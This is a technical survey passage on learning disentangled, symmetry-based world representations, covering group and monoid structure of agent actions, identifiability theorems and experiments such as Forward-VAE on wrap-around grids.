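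The encoder still works in this case, because the same code fits the second world with a rotation of 240 degrees. With four colours, the arrangement of the codes may be wrong as well. Suppose the learner places red, green, blue and yellow in that order on the corners of a square centred on zero, but the true cycle is red, blue, green, yellow. Red and blue are on opposite corners, so one code is minus the other. A matrix that takes red to blue must then take blue back to red, but green should follow blue. No matrix can represent the cycle until the learner rearranges the codes.

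In the three-colour case, a single transition is enough to tell the two worlds apart if the data include the action. If the agent can also step backwards through the colours, a film that shows green following red without recording the action fits both worlds, because the change could be a forward step in the first or a backward step in the second.

The theorem also gives the wrong number of alternative worlds. With n smaller groups and at least m values along each dimension, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues count at least n(m!) − 1 alternatives, which is 5 for one cycle of three colours. But a cyclic group of three members can act on three colours in only three ways, the two cycles and leaving every colour unchanged, so at most two alternatives exist. The formula counts red-green-blue and green-blue-red as different orders, although they are the same cycle. In larger worlds, the formula's count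 can be far too low. The grid with four columns, rows and colours has six possible cyclic orders for each factor, which gives 6³ = 216 worlds and 215 alternatives, but the formula gives 71.

The conclusion still holds because it needs only one alternative, but it requires the code to represent different world states differently, a condition the theorem omits. A constant code, which gives every state the same representation, fails this condition yet is equivariant in both colour worlds.

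### How many numbers a linear code needs

An agent can learn from transitions how its codes change, but the code needs enough dimensions for that change to be a matrix multiplication. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues claimed that, on an N-by-N wrap-around grid, a linear disentangled code with two real dimensions must be constant. The odd-or-even code already disproved this, but only for even N, because N steps right must leave the code unchanged.

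Their proof also assumes that the representation uses one number for each direction of movement. If the row's part may have no dimensions, the column's part can have both. A circular code for the column that ignores the row is then another counterexample for any N greater than 1.

Both counterexamples lose information. A linear disentangled code that keeps all positions distinct does need four dimensions when N is greater than 2. Suppose the code used only one number for the column. Each step right would then either keep that number or flip its sign, so it could take at most two values as the object moved along a row. The row's part of the code would not change, so with three or more columns, at least two positions in the same row would share a code. The same argument applies to the rows, so row and column each need at least two numbers, and the circular code shows that four in total are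 enough.

On a square grid, linearity requires all four numbers, even if the code mixes columns with rows. Matrices that commute and return to the identity after N repetitions can only rotate planes and flip lines. Three dimensions can hold either one plane and one line, which distinguish at most 2N positions, or three lines, which distinguish at most eight. Both are fewer than the grid's N² positions when N is at least 3.

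A grid with three columns and four rows, however, fits on a single circle if each step right is a turn of 120 degrees and each step up is a turn of 90 degrees. Two numbers then give all 12 positions different codes, but column and row share the same part of the code, so disentangling them requires extra dimensions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a network called Forward-VAE on transitions to learn a circular code with four numbers.

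### Encoders for every possible picture

The bumped triangle was one case where a continuous encoder fails. The impossibility proof by Bouchacourt and colleagues is easier to follow with an image of three pixels arranged in a ring. A shift moves each pixel one place around the ring.

The scheme requires the code to have a location part that records only the shift. This part has the same three possible values for every picture. No encoder can meet these requirements for the all-black picture (0, 0, 0), because a shift must change the location part but leaves this picture unchanged.

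Leaving out the uniform pictures does not help a continuous encoder. The pictures (1 − t, t, 0) change gradually from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) as t rises from 0 to 1, and none of them is uniform. The last picture is a shifted copy of the first, so its location part must be different. The location part can take only three values, so it has to jump somewhere along the way. The general proof has the same form. The space of all images is connected, and a continuous function cannot map a connected space onto several isolated points.

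The theorem depends on two assumptions that need not hold for an agent. The first is that the encoder covers every image in a continuous space. The grid world with one square object produces only 64 images, and a continuous function can take any values at 64 separate points. The function may still be hard for a network to learn if similar images need very different codes.

The second assumption is that the location part stores nothing else. Without it, the three-pixel picture (x₁, x₂, x₃) has a continuous code that loses no information. The average brightness forms the invariant part, and the location part is the complex number

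x₁ + ωx₂ + ω²x₃, with ω = exp(2πi/3).

A shift multiplies this number by ω, which rotates it by 120 degrees. During the fade, the number moves in a straight line from 1 to ω, and it is zero for uniform pictures. The location part now also records how strongly the pixels differ.

In larger images, the location part needs far more dimensions. If an image has 800 pixels and a cycle of ten shifts moves every pixel through ten places, the pixels form 80 rings of ten. An invertible linear code can keep only 80 numbers unchanged, in effect one sum for each ring. The other 720 dimensions must change, so the code cannot confine the shift to two numbers.

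Bouchacourt and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a shift may change the whole code. For a cycle of ten, they divide the code into blocks of ten numbers and move every entry in each block by one place. They prove that an invertible linear encoder can match this operator to any cyclic transformation that moves every pixel.

Bouchacourt and colleagues gave both kinds of model pairs of pictures and the rotation between them. A network that confined rotation to two numbers failed on many of 2,000 random shapes, replacing them with stereotyped ones. A linear autoencoder with the distributed operator learned the rotations. They concede that a larger network of the first kind might eventually have succeeded.

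Even the raw image satisfies the looser definition, since a shift moves its pixels. A representation can therefore pass this test without encoding location in a separate part.

### Actions that affect few factors

A record of actions fixes how a given code changes. It does not automatically identify the factors, as Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) demonstrate in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. An example on the pattern of theirs has two factors and an action of adjustable strength a:

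z₁′ = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + a + noise,  z₂′ = 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise.

The noise terms are independent and normal, with equal variance. For the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ from the disc example, the same system reads

u₁′ = 0.8u₁ + 0.71a + noise,  u₂′ = 0.2u₂ + 0.71a + noise.

The rotated noise is still independent and normal. Both models predict the same pictures after every sequence of actions, so we cannot tell them apart from the data. But their links differ, since the action affects one factor in the first model and both coordinates in the second.

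Lachapelle and colleagues use this difference. They assume that each action affects few factors, and among the models that fit the data they choose one with the fewest links from actions to coordinates. In the example, counting links between the factors over time instead would favour the rotated model, which has two such links, while the unrotated model has four.

Under their theorem, the coordinate for one factor can contain traces of a second factor only if every action that affects the first also affects the second. Consider a scene with a tree, a ball and a remote-controlled robot, where the controls directly affect only the robot. The robot gets a coordinate that depends only on the robot. No action directly affects the tree or the ball, so the actions alone do not guarantee that their coordinates are free of each other or of the robot. A parallel theorem uses sparse links between the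 factors over time, which can separate factors that the actions may leave mixed. For instance, the robot's next position depends on the tree, because the robot may run into it, but the tree's position does not depend on the robot or the ball.

Separation does not require an action for each factor alone. If one action changes column and row, a second changes row and colour, and a third changes column and colour, then no factor's set of actions contains another's. The theorem then separates all three, up to their order and a rescaling of each coordinate (which may be nonlinear), if its other assumptions hold:

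- The picture determines the factors, apart from random noise, and the map between them is smooth in both directions. A pillar that hides the object violates this.
- Factors do not affect one another within a single time step. A camera that takes pictures too slowly may violate this, because a collision and its consequences then fall into the same step.
- The learned model fits the distribution of the data exactly, which in general takes unlimited data, and has the right number of coordinates.
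- The actions influence the factors strongly and variably enough.

The last condition excludes an agent that can move only diagonally across an open floor. Each of its two actions changes both the eastward and northward positions in fixed proportion, so a model using those coordinates needs four links between actions and coordinates. A model using coordinates along the two diagonals needs only two links and fits the data equally well. Choosing the sparsest model would therefore select the diagonals, as separate control did, regardless of which coordinates the designer considered true.

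### Interactions that switch a factor's behaviour

Instead of sparsity, *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each factor behaves in one of two ways at each step, depending on whether the agent interacts with it. A door, for example, stays as it is unless the agent pushes it. The learner knows the agent's action, but not which factors it affects.

Two factors with normal noise show why this helps. Suppose an interaction raises a factor's mean from 0 to 1. The table gives the means of the true factors and of their rotated mixture.

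| Interaction with | True factors | Rotated mixture |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| the first | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| the second | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| both | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Each true factor has two possible means, but each rotated coordinate has three, so a model that allows only two modes per coordinate cannot use the rotated code.

The theorem requires every factor to have a distinct pattern of interactions, so no two factors can always switch together or always in opposition, and none can stay in one mode throughout. If the patterns do not depend on the previous state, K factors need only ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 different actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. R actions give 2^R possible on-off patterns. Removing the two constant patterns and counting each remaining pattern and its opposite as one leaves 2^(R−1) − 1, so four actions are enough for seven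 factors and five are enough for fifteen. Earlier theorems with a similar set-up required 2K + 1 conditions, which is 31 for fifteen factors.

The two modes must also differ in one of two ways. Either the interaction changes more than the mean of a normal distribution, for instance its spread, or its effect depends on the previous state in a different way for each factor. Moving objects often satisfy the second condition, because the effect of a collision depends on each object's own position and velocity.

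Lippe and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 18 factors, such as the state of the microwave and the position of a plate. They matched each factor to one learned coordinate, which explained 96% of the factor's variance on average, compared with 63% for the best of three earlier methods. The positions of the plate and an egg stayed partly mixed, probably because the agent could hold only one at a time and the two could not overlap. In a second simulation, with a three-fingered robot, the average was 97%. Lippe and colleagues counted a cube's position, velocity and rotation as one factor in that test because the three always shared the same interactions.

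One of the earlier methods, a version of the sparsity approach by Lachapelle and colleagues, failed to find the factors even on a simpler benchmark where its assumptions mostly held. The theorems apply to models that fit the data perfectly, and training may not produce one.

Another line of work does not need a record of actions. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues proved in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) that pairs of observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention can identify both the factors and the causal links between them. Such pairs are hard for an agent to collect because the two observations must differ only through the intervention and its consequences, and in most environments other things happen between observations.

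### Proofs for current world models

Many recent world models learn without reconstructing images. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies one such method, which trains an encoder to predict one observation's code from another's while keeping the codes close to a normal distribution. If the true factors are normally distributed and some further assumptions hold, the method recovers the world state up to a linear transformation. Related work describes the remaining ambiguity as a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

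This is the same ambiguity as in the disc example, and how much it matters depends on the task. Rotation preserves distances, so an agent can still plan towards a goal by reducing the distance between its current code and the goal's code. *DSReg* (2026) argues that a mixture of factors is not enough for a controller that moves one object or a monitor that watches one factor, and proposes a method to recover each factor separately, also without reconstruction.

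The guarantee depends on how the agent behaves while collecting data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports that on Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for targets, the method could identify the state from evenly spread random movements but not from those of a goal-directed policy. Such a policy visits only a small part of the possible states. An agent that already performs its task well may therefore produce poor data for learning a general representation.

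A model that represents the state correctly still has to learn what actions do, as in the colour worlds. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) makes this point about the LeJEPA result, which uses pairs of observations without actions. The paper studies when a model identifies both the state and the average effect of each action.

*IADD-TR* (2026) treats actions as interventions and divides the state into an observable and a latent component. Under its assumptions, the observable component can be recovered exactly, and each latent factor can be recovered up to order and an invertible rescaling. Recovering the observable component requires data on what happens when the agent does nothing. Recovering the latent factors requires smooth probability densities and enough variety in the combinations of state and action that lead to the same observable state. An agent that always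 acts, or always acts the same way in a given situation, may not provide this data.

*World Action Verifier* (2026) takes the separated blocks from the sparsity theorem as given and also assumes that an action can be inferred from the change in some of them. In the four-column grid, for example, the column before and after a move is enough to tell "left" from "right". The paper's guarantee therefore depends on both this assumption and those of the sparsity theorem.

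The results on sparse actions and two-mode interactions do not require the agent's actions to be reversible. In Lippe and colleagues' kitchen environment, for example, turning on the stove cooks the egg in the pan, and no later action makes it raw again.

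## Worlds whose transformations do not form a group

The symmetry-based definition requires transformations to form a group, so it does not cover irreversible actions such as cooking an egg. Walls also cause problems, even though walking into one is not really irreversible. Dean and colleagues propose a framework for both cases. They first work out how an agent's actions combine, then check whether the result is a group.

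### When two sequences of moves count as the same

The framework treats a world as a graph whose nodes are world states and whose arrows are transitions labelled with agent actions. At most one arrow with a given label leaves each state, so actions are deterministic. A "do nothing" action leads from each state back to itself.

An agent can combine its actions into infinitely many sequences, but many of these have the same effect. Dean and colleagues count two sequences as equivalent if, whatever the starting state, both lead to the same end state. Equivalent sequences form a class, and two classes are combined by performing a sequence from one and then a sequence from the other.

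Their running example is the two-by-two wrap-around grid. States 0 and 1 are the left and right squares of the upper row, and states 2 and 3 are those of the lower row. Four digits describe a move by listing where it leads from states 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The grid's four transformations are the classes 0123 ("do nothing"), 2301 ("up" or "down"), 1032 ("left" or "right") and 3210 (a vertical move and a horizontal one).

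Dean and colleagues prove that the classes form a group exactly when the world meets two conditions:

1. Every agent action is possible in every state.
2. Every class has an inverse, a single class that undoes it from every state.

The grid meets both. Moves also have the same effects from every state, a property Dean and colleagues call action homogeneity. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, they point out that this makes the algebra much easier to learn. If two sequences end in the same place when started from one state, they do so from every state, so one comparison is enough. There are also exactly as many classes as states.

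Even when transformations form a group, an agent may not be able to tell two of them apart from a single trial. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and the agent can swap the first two cups or the last two. Each swap undoes itself, and combining the swaps generates a group of all six rearrangements of the cups. But there are only three states, one for each position of the ball. When the ball is under the third cup, swapping the first two has the same result as doing nothing, so the agent needs another trial with the ball under a different cup to distinguish them.

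### One wall, 26 classes

Now put a wall between states 0 and 1, and let a blocked move leave the agent where it is. The agent can still get from one to the other by going round the edge of the grid. The moves become

U = 2301, L = 1132, R = 0032,

where U is "up" (or "down"), L is "left" and R is "right". Only two outcomes have changed: "right" from state 0 and "left" from state 1 now do nothing.

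To combine two moves, look up each digit of the first in the second. For example, L takes state 0 to 1, and R takes 1 to 0, so "left then right" begins with 0. A few combinations already give several new classes:

| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| Up, then left | 3211 |
| Left, then up | 3310 |
| Left, then right | 0023 |
| Right, then left | 1123 |
| Left twice | 1123 |

The last two sequences belong to the same class. Dean and colleagues found 26 classes in total with a program that extends sequences step by step until no new classes appear.

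One can also get this number by hand. Every sequence either returns the agent to its starting row or takes it to the other row. For each starting row, the sequence keeps the column, swaps it, sends both columns to the left or sends both to the right. This gives 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 candidates. Any step left or right merges the two columns for the starting row from which the agent has ended up beside the wall, and a sequence without such steps never changes the column. A sequence that swaps the columns for one starting row must therefore merge them for the other. That excludes three combinations (keep and swap, swap and keep, swap and swap), each with or without a change of row. The remaining 26 all occur.

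In this world, the agent can undo any individual step, but the action "left" has no inverse. From state 0, "left" moves the agent to state 1, and "right" moves it back. From state 1, "left" does nothing. Because "left" ends in state 1 in both cases, no single sequence of actions can always return the agent to the state it started from. The second condition therefore fails, and the 26 classes form a monoid, which has a "do nothing" member but need not have inverses. Dean and colleagues prove that any world that meets the first condition gives a monoid.

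They also list this algebra as commutative, meaning that the order of moves never matters, but the entry should be "no" because order does matter in their own transition table. From state 0, up then right takes the agent to state 2 and then to 3, while right then up leaves it in 0 and then takes it to 2.

### A movable block and a consumable

Like walls, a block that the agent can push can prevent the transformations from forming a group. Dean and colleagues also describe a ring with an agent and such a block. Their transition table has 12 states, one for each combination of the agent's four possible positions and the block's three. There are 17 classes.

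Much of this structure comes from action sequences that leave the block at the same distance from the agent, whatever the distance was at the start. For example, after two steps right, the block is always directly to the agent's right, whether the agent pushed it twice, pushed it once or only caught up with it. In 12 of the 17 classes, the final distance is the same from every start. Each step can still be undone, but how depends on the state. If the agent stepped right without pushing the block, one step left is enough. If it pushed the block, it has to push it right three more times, so that both go all the way round to where they were.

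In the third example, the ring has four places and a single consumable, such as a piece of food, that the agent can eat at only one of them. Eating is irreversible. If trying to eat elsewhere does nothing, the action sequences fall into 64 classes. Each class is defined by the agent's net movement (four possibilities) and the set of starting places from which the agent would eat the food during the sequence (2⁴ = 16 possibilities).

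### Blocked moves and forbidden moves

A designer can instead prevent the agent from choosing impossible moves. Dean and colleagues note that both treatments are common in reinforcement learning. The table shows how the number of classes changes.

| World | States | Classes if impossible moves do nothing | Classes if they are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with a wall | 4 | 26 | 59 |
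| Ring with a block | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Ring with a consumable | 8 | 64 | 20 |

The grid without a wall and the ring with a block contain no impossible moves, so the treatment makes no difference there.

In the world with the wall, forbidding moves produces more classes because sequences now also differ in where they are possible. If a dash marks a starting state from which an action is impossible, "left" becomes 1–32 and "right" becomes –032. "Left twice" is then ––23 and "right then left" is –123, although the two were equivalent before. However, "right" now undoes "left" wherever "left" is possible. In the earlier version, "left" had no single inverse because a bump against the wall counted as a successful "left".

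For the consumable, forbidding moves has the opposite effect. Sequences without eating give four classes. A sequence that includes eating works from only one of four starting places and can end at any of four, which gives another 16. A sequence that includes eating twice is never possible. Dean and colleagues leave the class of never-possible sequences out of their count of 20 for the consumable, but include it in their count of 59 for the wall, where "left, left, up, left, left" is one such sequence. If the class is included in both counts, the totals are 59 for the wall and 21 for the consumable.

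The algebra therefore depends on both the world and how the designer connects the agent to it. Under both treatments, the wall is in the same place and the agent can reach the same squares, but the algebra has 26 elements in one case and 59 in the other. This complicates the idea that a good representation should reflect the structure of the world's transformations.

The number of classes is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to learn. A ring with 20 places and one consumable has only 40 states, but it has about 21 million classes if impossible moves do nothing and 420 if they are forbidden (leaving out the never-possible class). An agent does not need to store these classes separately, because it can work out the effect of any sequence of actions from the effects of single steps, and the wall changes only two of those.

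### Equivariance and disentanglement without inverses

The equivariance condition carries over to monoids almost unchanged. It still reads

f(a·w) = a·f(w),

where a is now any class of action sequences. Nothing in this equation requires the agent to be able to reverse a.

Suppose an agent on a ring of four places carries one match, which it can strike anywhere. The code could represent the agent's place with two numbers, as a point on a circle, and the match with a third, which is 1 if the match is unused and 0 if it is spent. A step rotates the first two numbers. Striking the match multiplies the third by 0, and no later multiplication can restore the 1. The code is equivariant, and every change is still a matrix multiplication.

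Disentanglement extends in the same way, except that the factors of the direct product may now be monoids. The ring with the match has 4 × 2 = 8 classes, which form the direct product of a group of four movements and a monoid of two elements ("do nothing" and "strike"). The code above represents the two factors separately, so it is disentangled even though striking the match can't be undone.

Dean and colleagues use small categories to model forbidden moves. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and two arrows combine only if the first ends where the second begins. ("Small" means that the objects and arrows form sets, which is always true of a finite world.) A monoid is the special case with one object, where any two arrows combine. A category with several objects can represent a move that is possible in only some states.

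In these worlds, the equation has to hold wherever the move is possible. If the code must also show which moves are impossible, it has to distinguish states 0 and 1 in the grid with the wall, because "left" is possible in only one of them. Dean and colleagues allow a separate encoder for each object, but their formula uses the same encoder before and after a move. They derive the condition from natural transformations, a concept in category theory, and their own definition of these requires the code after the move to come from the encoder of the object where the arrow ends.

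They conclude that each part of a disentangled code has its own equivariance condition, so an agent could learn the parts independently, perhaps with different algorithms. Their derivation assumes that the encoder splits into separate encoders for the factors, which is part of what they set out to show. The assumption is reasonable if moves connect all the values of each factor, because a part of the code that never changes when another factor moves must then be the same for all of that other factor's values.

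The extended definition keeps one weakness of the original, since a code that is the same for every state still satisfies it when all moves are possible. It applies to the grid with the wall but leaves nothing to disentangle there. The effect of "left" on the column depends on the row, so no code can update its column part without using the row part. No other split works either. Since 26 = 2 × 13, splitting the monoid into two smaller ones would require one with two members and one with 13. The two-member factor would supply a class, other than "do nothing", that commutes with all 26, but no such class exists.

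### What the framework leaves out

Dean and colleagues restrict the framework to changes that the agent causes, so it does not cover a flickering light or another car on the road. It also excludes random outcomes, since each action has at most one result in each state. The program that computes the classes also requires a finite number of states and actions.

The framework assumes that the agent observes the complete world state. In the preprint, Dean and colleagues defend this as a starting point because an agent with partial observations should ideally end up with nearly the same representation as one that sees everything. That holds only if the agent can recover the missing information, for instance by remembering or by looking again.

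The preprint also defends the use of discrete states. An agent's sensors cannot register extremely small changes, so the states it perceives should be separated by jumps. But if a robot moves by an imperceptible amount a hundred times, what it sees may be different at the end. The same action then sometimes changes the perceived state and sometimes does not, which conflicts with the rule that an action has only one outcome in each state.

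One argument for learning the algebra is that it could carry over between worlds. Dean and colleagues imagine two worlds that differ only by a constant shift in the sensor readings, such as a change of colour. Actions combine in the same way in both, so an agent that had learned the algebra in one would only have to adjust how it reads its sensors in the other. This is plausible, but the paper contains no learning experiments and no evidence that an agent with such a representation learns faster or transfers better. They leave the design of learning algorithms to future work, along with the question of when reversible and irreversible actions can be disentangled.

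### Keeping the group and allowing exceptions

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggested a different response in 2019. Adding an object to the wrap-around world breaks the group structure near the object, but the structure still holds locally elsewhere. An agent could start from this local regularity and learn an approximately disentangled representation.

The approximation can be very good for a wall. A single wall between two squares changes the outcome of two of the 16 combinations of state and move in a two-by-two grid, two of 64 in a four-by-four grid, and two of 40,000 in a 100-by-100 grid. An agent could keep separate codes for column and row, use the ordinary rule for each move, and store the two exceptions. The exact algebra doesn't allow this, because even one exception means the transformations no longer form a group.

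Later work in reinforcement learning has developed the idea of approximate symmetry, although it usually means something slightly different by "symmetry". There, a symmetry g transforms the whole scene and the agent's action together, and leaves rewards and transition probabilities unchanged:

R(g·w, g·a) = R(w, a) and T(g·w′ | g·w, g·a) = T(w′ | w, a).

The grid with the wall still has an exact symmetry of this kind, because its mirror image behaves identically once we swap "left" and "right". The ring with the block also has one, if we shift the agent and the block together. Whether a symmetry is broken can depend on what the state includes. For example, fixed obstacles break rotational symmetry if the state includes only the agent and its goal, but including the obstacles and rotating them too would restore it.

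*Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (2021) presents an early method that builds an equivariant network and then relaxes the constraint, so symmetry becomes a preference that the data can override. It applies the method to simulated walking and swimming robots, some of which have an exact left-right symmetry but only an approximate front-back one.

If the constraint stays strict, the loss depends on how badly the symmetry fails. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) bounds this loss for road networks, whose layouts are only roughly symmetric under rotation. The bound depends on the largest errors in rewards and transitions. If both are zero, an equivariant policy can be optimal.

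A few local failures can still affect estimates far away. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, compare the true environment with a symmetric version of it that averages rewards and transitions over all the transformations. Let ε_R be the error in the reward for a given state and action, and ε_P the error in the transition probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). One update of the action values is then wrong by at most

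δ = ε_R + 2γ·V_max·ε_P,

where V_max is the largest possible value. Each update uses the estimated values of the next states, so errors spread backwards to states from which the agent can reach the obstacle. The final error anywhere is at most the largest δ divided by 1 − γ.

Suppose an obstacle blocks a move that is free in the three rotated versions of the same situation. The averaged model gives the blocked move a 75% chance of success when the true chance is zero, so ε_P is 0.75. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, V_max is 10, δ is 13.5 and the bound is 135. Values can differ by at most 20, so the bound does not limit the error in this case. It does indicate how the error can spread, and Chang and colleagues show in a grid world that a strictly equivariant agent can fail to learn.

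Their remedy is to use symmetry only where it holds. They train two networks to predict the result of each action, one that must respect the symmetry and one without this constraint. Where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount, a learned switch selects an ordinary value network, and elsewhere it selects an equivariant one. If the switch were always right, the error due to broken symmetry would disappear.

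In the grid world, the switching method matched the strictly equivariant agent when there were no obstacles. As Chang and colleagues added obstacles, the strict agent's performance fell fastest, while the switching method still performed well. Methods that relax the symmetry everywhere did only slightly better than an ordinary agent. These results are averages over five random seeds.

Results on simulated robots were more mixed. The switching method did best on a four-legged walker and on a robot arm that had to reach a target position and orientation, where the strict method and one of the relaxed methods became unstable or collapsed. But strict equivariance gave a higher final score on a swimmer with nearly exact symmetry, and an ordinary agent eventually did slightly better on a one-legged hopper. The extra networks also slow training.

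The approach depends on exceptions being local. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that when something breaks the symmetry everywhere, as gravity does, the switch mostly selects the ordinary network and the benefit is small. Their agents also received coordinates instead of images, so the experiments test how symmetry helps an agent learn values and policies, not whether it could learn a suitable representation from pixels.

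These methods still need someone to specify the symmetry. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tries to learn it, using pairs of transformations, one that changes the features and one that relabels the agent's actions. If K such transformations are valid for a fraction ρ of the data, the paper estimates that they multiply the effective amount of data in the symmetric regions by about 1 + (K − 1)ρ. For example, four transformations that hold for half the data would multiply it by about 2.5.

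## Learning experiments in small worlds with known factors

To check whether a network has learned a disentangled representation, researchers need a world whose factors they know. Most use a version of the wrap-around grid, or pictures of objects that turn through a fixed set of angles. Their experiments differ mainly in how much of the disentangled structure the designer specifies in advance.

### Still pictures lose the cycles

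In the 2018 paper, Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a successor to β-VAE, on still pictures of a wrap-around grid with one object. The network received no labels and no record of actions. It learned a code of roughly the form

f(x, y, c) ≈ (λ₁x, λ₂y, λ₃c),

where the λs are constants. Column, row and colour each had their own entry, as in the plain code, so a step across the edge still makes an entry jump and the cycles are lost.

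Adding extra numbers to the code did not help. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave CCI-VAE four numbers for a grid without colour, enough to represent two circles, but the network used only two of them. An experiment by Quessard and colleagues suggests why. In their pictures, balls in nearby positions overlap, so the network gives them similar codes. Balls at opposite edges don't overlap, although a single step leads from one to the other. When Quessard and colleagues replaced each picture with a list of zeros and a single 1 marking the ball's square, no two observations overlapped, and neither of the two variational autoencoders they tried found any structure.

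Caselles-Dupré and colleagues added the cycles afterwards by keeping the two-number code and training a second network to predict how each agent action changes it. This network learned the jump at the edge. Together, the code and the second network approximately meet the symmetry-based definition, but not its linear version.

### One matrix per action

Forward-VAE, from the same 2019 paper, learns the code and the effect of the actions together. Its data are triples of a picture, an action and the next picture. Each of the four actions a has a matrix A_a, and training minimises

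reconstruction error + γ · KL + ‖A_a z − z′‖²,

where z and z′ are the codes of the two pictures. The last term is small when multiplying the old code by the action's matrix gives the new code. The weight γ starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% after every batch. With 15,000 transitions, batches of 128 and 35 passes through the data, it ends at about a billionth, so the pull towards a normal prior affects only the early part of training.

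The designers fixed most of each matrix by hand. For "left" and "right" it has the form

[·, ·, 0, 0; ·, ·, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0, 1],

where the dots are trainable. The matrices for "up" and "down" have their trainable block at the other end. Horizontal moves can thus change only the first two numbers of the code, and vertical moves only the last two. The network still had to discover that each block should be a rotation, and it did. The blocks turned the code by about 60 degrees per step, and their mean squared difference from ideal rotations was of the order of 10⁻⁴.

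When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made every entry of the matrices trainable, the code still changed linearly with each action, but it mixed column and row. The separation therefore came from the block structure, not from learning to predict.

They also tested whether the code helps with a simple task, predicting which action led from one code to the next. They trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees, on codes from Forward-VAE, CCI-VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, varying the depth of the trees and the number of examples. With enough data and deep enough trees, the predictor reached 100% accuracy with every code. Forward-VAE's linear code was best when the trees had to be shallow, and CCI-VAE's two-number code was best when data were scarce. The advantages were small, and they call the results preliminary.

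Tonnaer and colleagues reproduced Forward-VAE's success in its original environment over ten runs, but got no reasonable results on their own image datasets.

### Actions as rotations in few planes

Quessard and colleagues assume only that every action is a rotation of the code, without specifying which part of the code each action may change. They build each action's rotation from rotations in single planes. A code with n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of coordinates, and each pair defines a plane. With n = 4, an action has six angles, one per plane, and its matrix is the product of the six rotations. The encoder scales every code to length 1, which rotations preserve.

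Training starts from one picture, encodes it, applies the matrices of the next few actions in turn, and decodes the result after each. The loss is

Σ (error of each predicted picture) + λ Σ_a Σ′ θ_ij(a)²,

where θ_ij(a) is the angle of action a in the plane of coordinates i and j, and Σ′ leaves out the action's largest angle. An action that turns the code in one plane pays no penalty, however large the angle.

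Suppose the grid has ten columns and ten rows, and training has found a good solution. The ball is in column 9, row 0, with the code (0.57, −0.42, 0.71, 0). "Right" rotates the first two coordinates by 36 degrees and gives (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), the code for column 0, so the decoder draws the ball at the left edge. If "right" also rotated another plane by 0.2 radians, the penalty would be λ × 0.2² = 0.04λ. Earlier in training, when the decoder draws the ball in the wrong place, training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the angles together to reduce the error in the picture, while the penalty shrinks every angle but the largest.

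On the ten-by-ten grid, the method learned almost exactly this solution, with rotations of 36 degrees in one plane for horizontal moves and in a separate plane for vertical ones. The sum of the squared surplus angles was 0.00012, compared with 0.32 without the penalty. Without it, the codes still formed the right pattern of two cycles, but each action changed several planes. When five or six coordinates were available, the method used only four. It also worked on the lists of zeros and ones on which the variational autoencoders had failed. For the rotating teapot with a changing background, one sequence of 1,000 random actions was enough, but the penalty had to be increased halfway through training because the angles sometimes collapsed otherwise.

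The method can predict pictures well without meeting the definition. In tests on pictures of cars and of simple shapes, each factor had five values, so five steps led back to the original picture. But for three of the four factors, the learned rotation was 36 degrees per step. Five steps therefore turn the code by 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of two coordinates even though the picture is the same. An equivariant code would have to equal its own negative in that plane, which is possible only if both coordinates are zero. Quessard and colleagues regard the extra symmetry as harmless because the decoder draws the correct picture from either code. Their loss compares only predicted pictures with true ones, so it does not penalize this mismatch. Forward-VAE's loss does, because it compares the predicted code with the encoder's code for the later picture.

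They also measured prediction errors over sequences of up to ten steps on a five-by-five grid, with 20 random seeds. When a network re-encoded its own predicted picture at every step, its predictions quickly got worse. Models that applied rotations to the code did better, and those trained with the penalty did best. All sequences started from the centre, so few went all the way round the grid during training. The penalty may have helped by favouring matrices that complete the cycle correctly even where the data seldom show a full cycle.

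### More and less prior knowledge

These methods for learning from transitions all need a label for each action. Painter, Prugel-Bennett and Hare, in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020), drop the labels and train a network to infer each action from the observations before and after it, while keeping the action's effect on the code linear. This is useful for learning from recordings of someone else's behaviour. To use the learned code for choosing actions, an agent must still find out which of its own actions corresponds to each inferred one.

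Tonnaer and colleagues go the other way and supply almost everything. They first define a measure of how far a code is from the linear version of the definition. Suppose each picture oₙ comes from one base picture by a known transformation gₙ. If the code is equivariant, undoing gₙ in the code should always lead back to the same point. The measure is the remaining spread,

(1/N) Σ ‖ρ(gₙ)⁻¹ h(oₙ) − M‖²,

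where ρ(g) is the matrix for g and M is the average of the points after undoing. The full definition takes the lowest value over all suitable choices of ρ and rescales the codes, and 0 is the best score.

With four columns, the circular code gives the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating them back by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees puts all four at (1, 0), so the spread is 0. If we centre the plain code at zero and place it on a line in the plane, the best rotation still leaves 60% of its variance. The measure therefore penalises a code for losing the cycle, which most older metrics do not do.

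The practical version handles only factors that are rotations in a plane. It also needs pictures of every combination of the sampled factor values, so it suits artificial datasets better than an agent's own experience.

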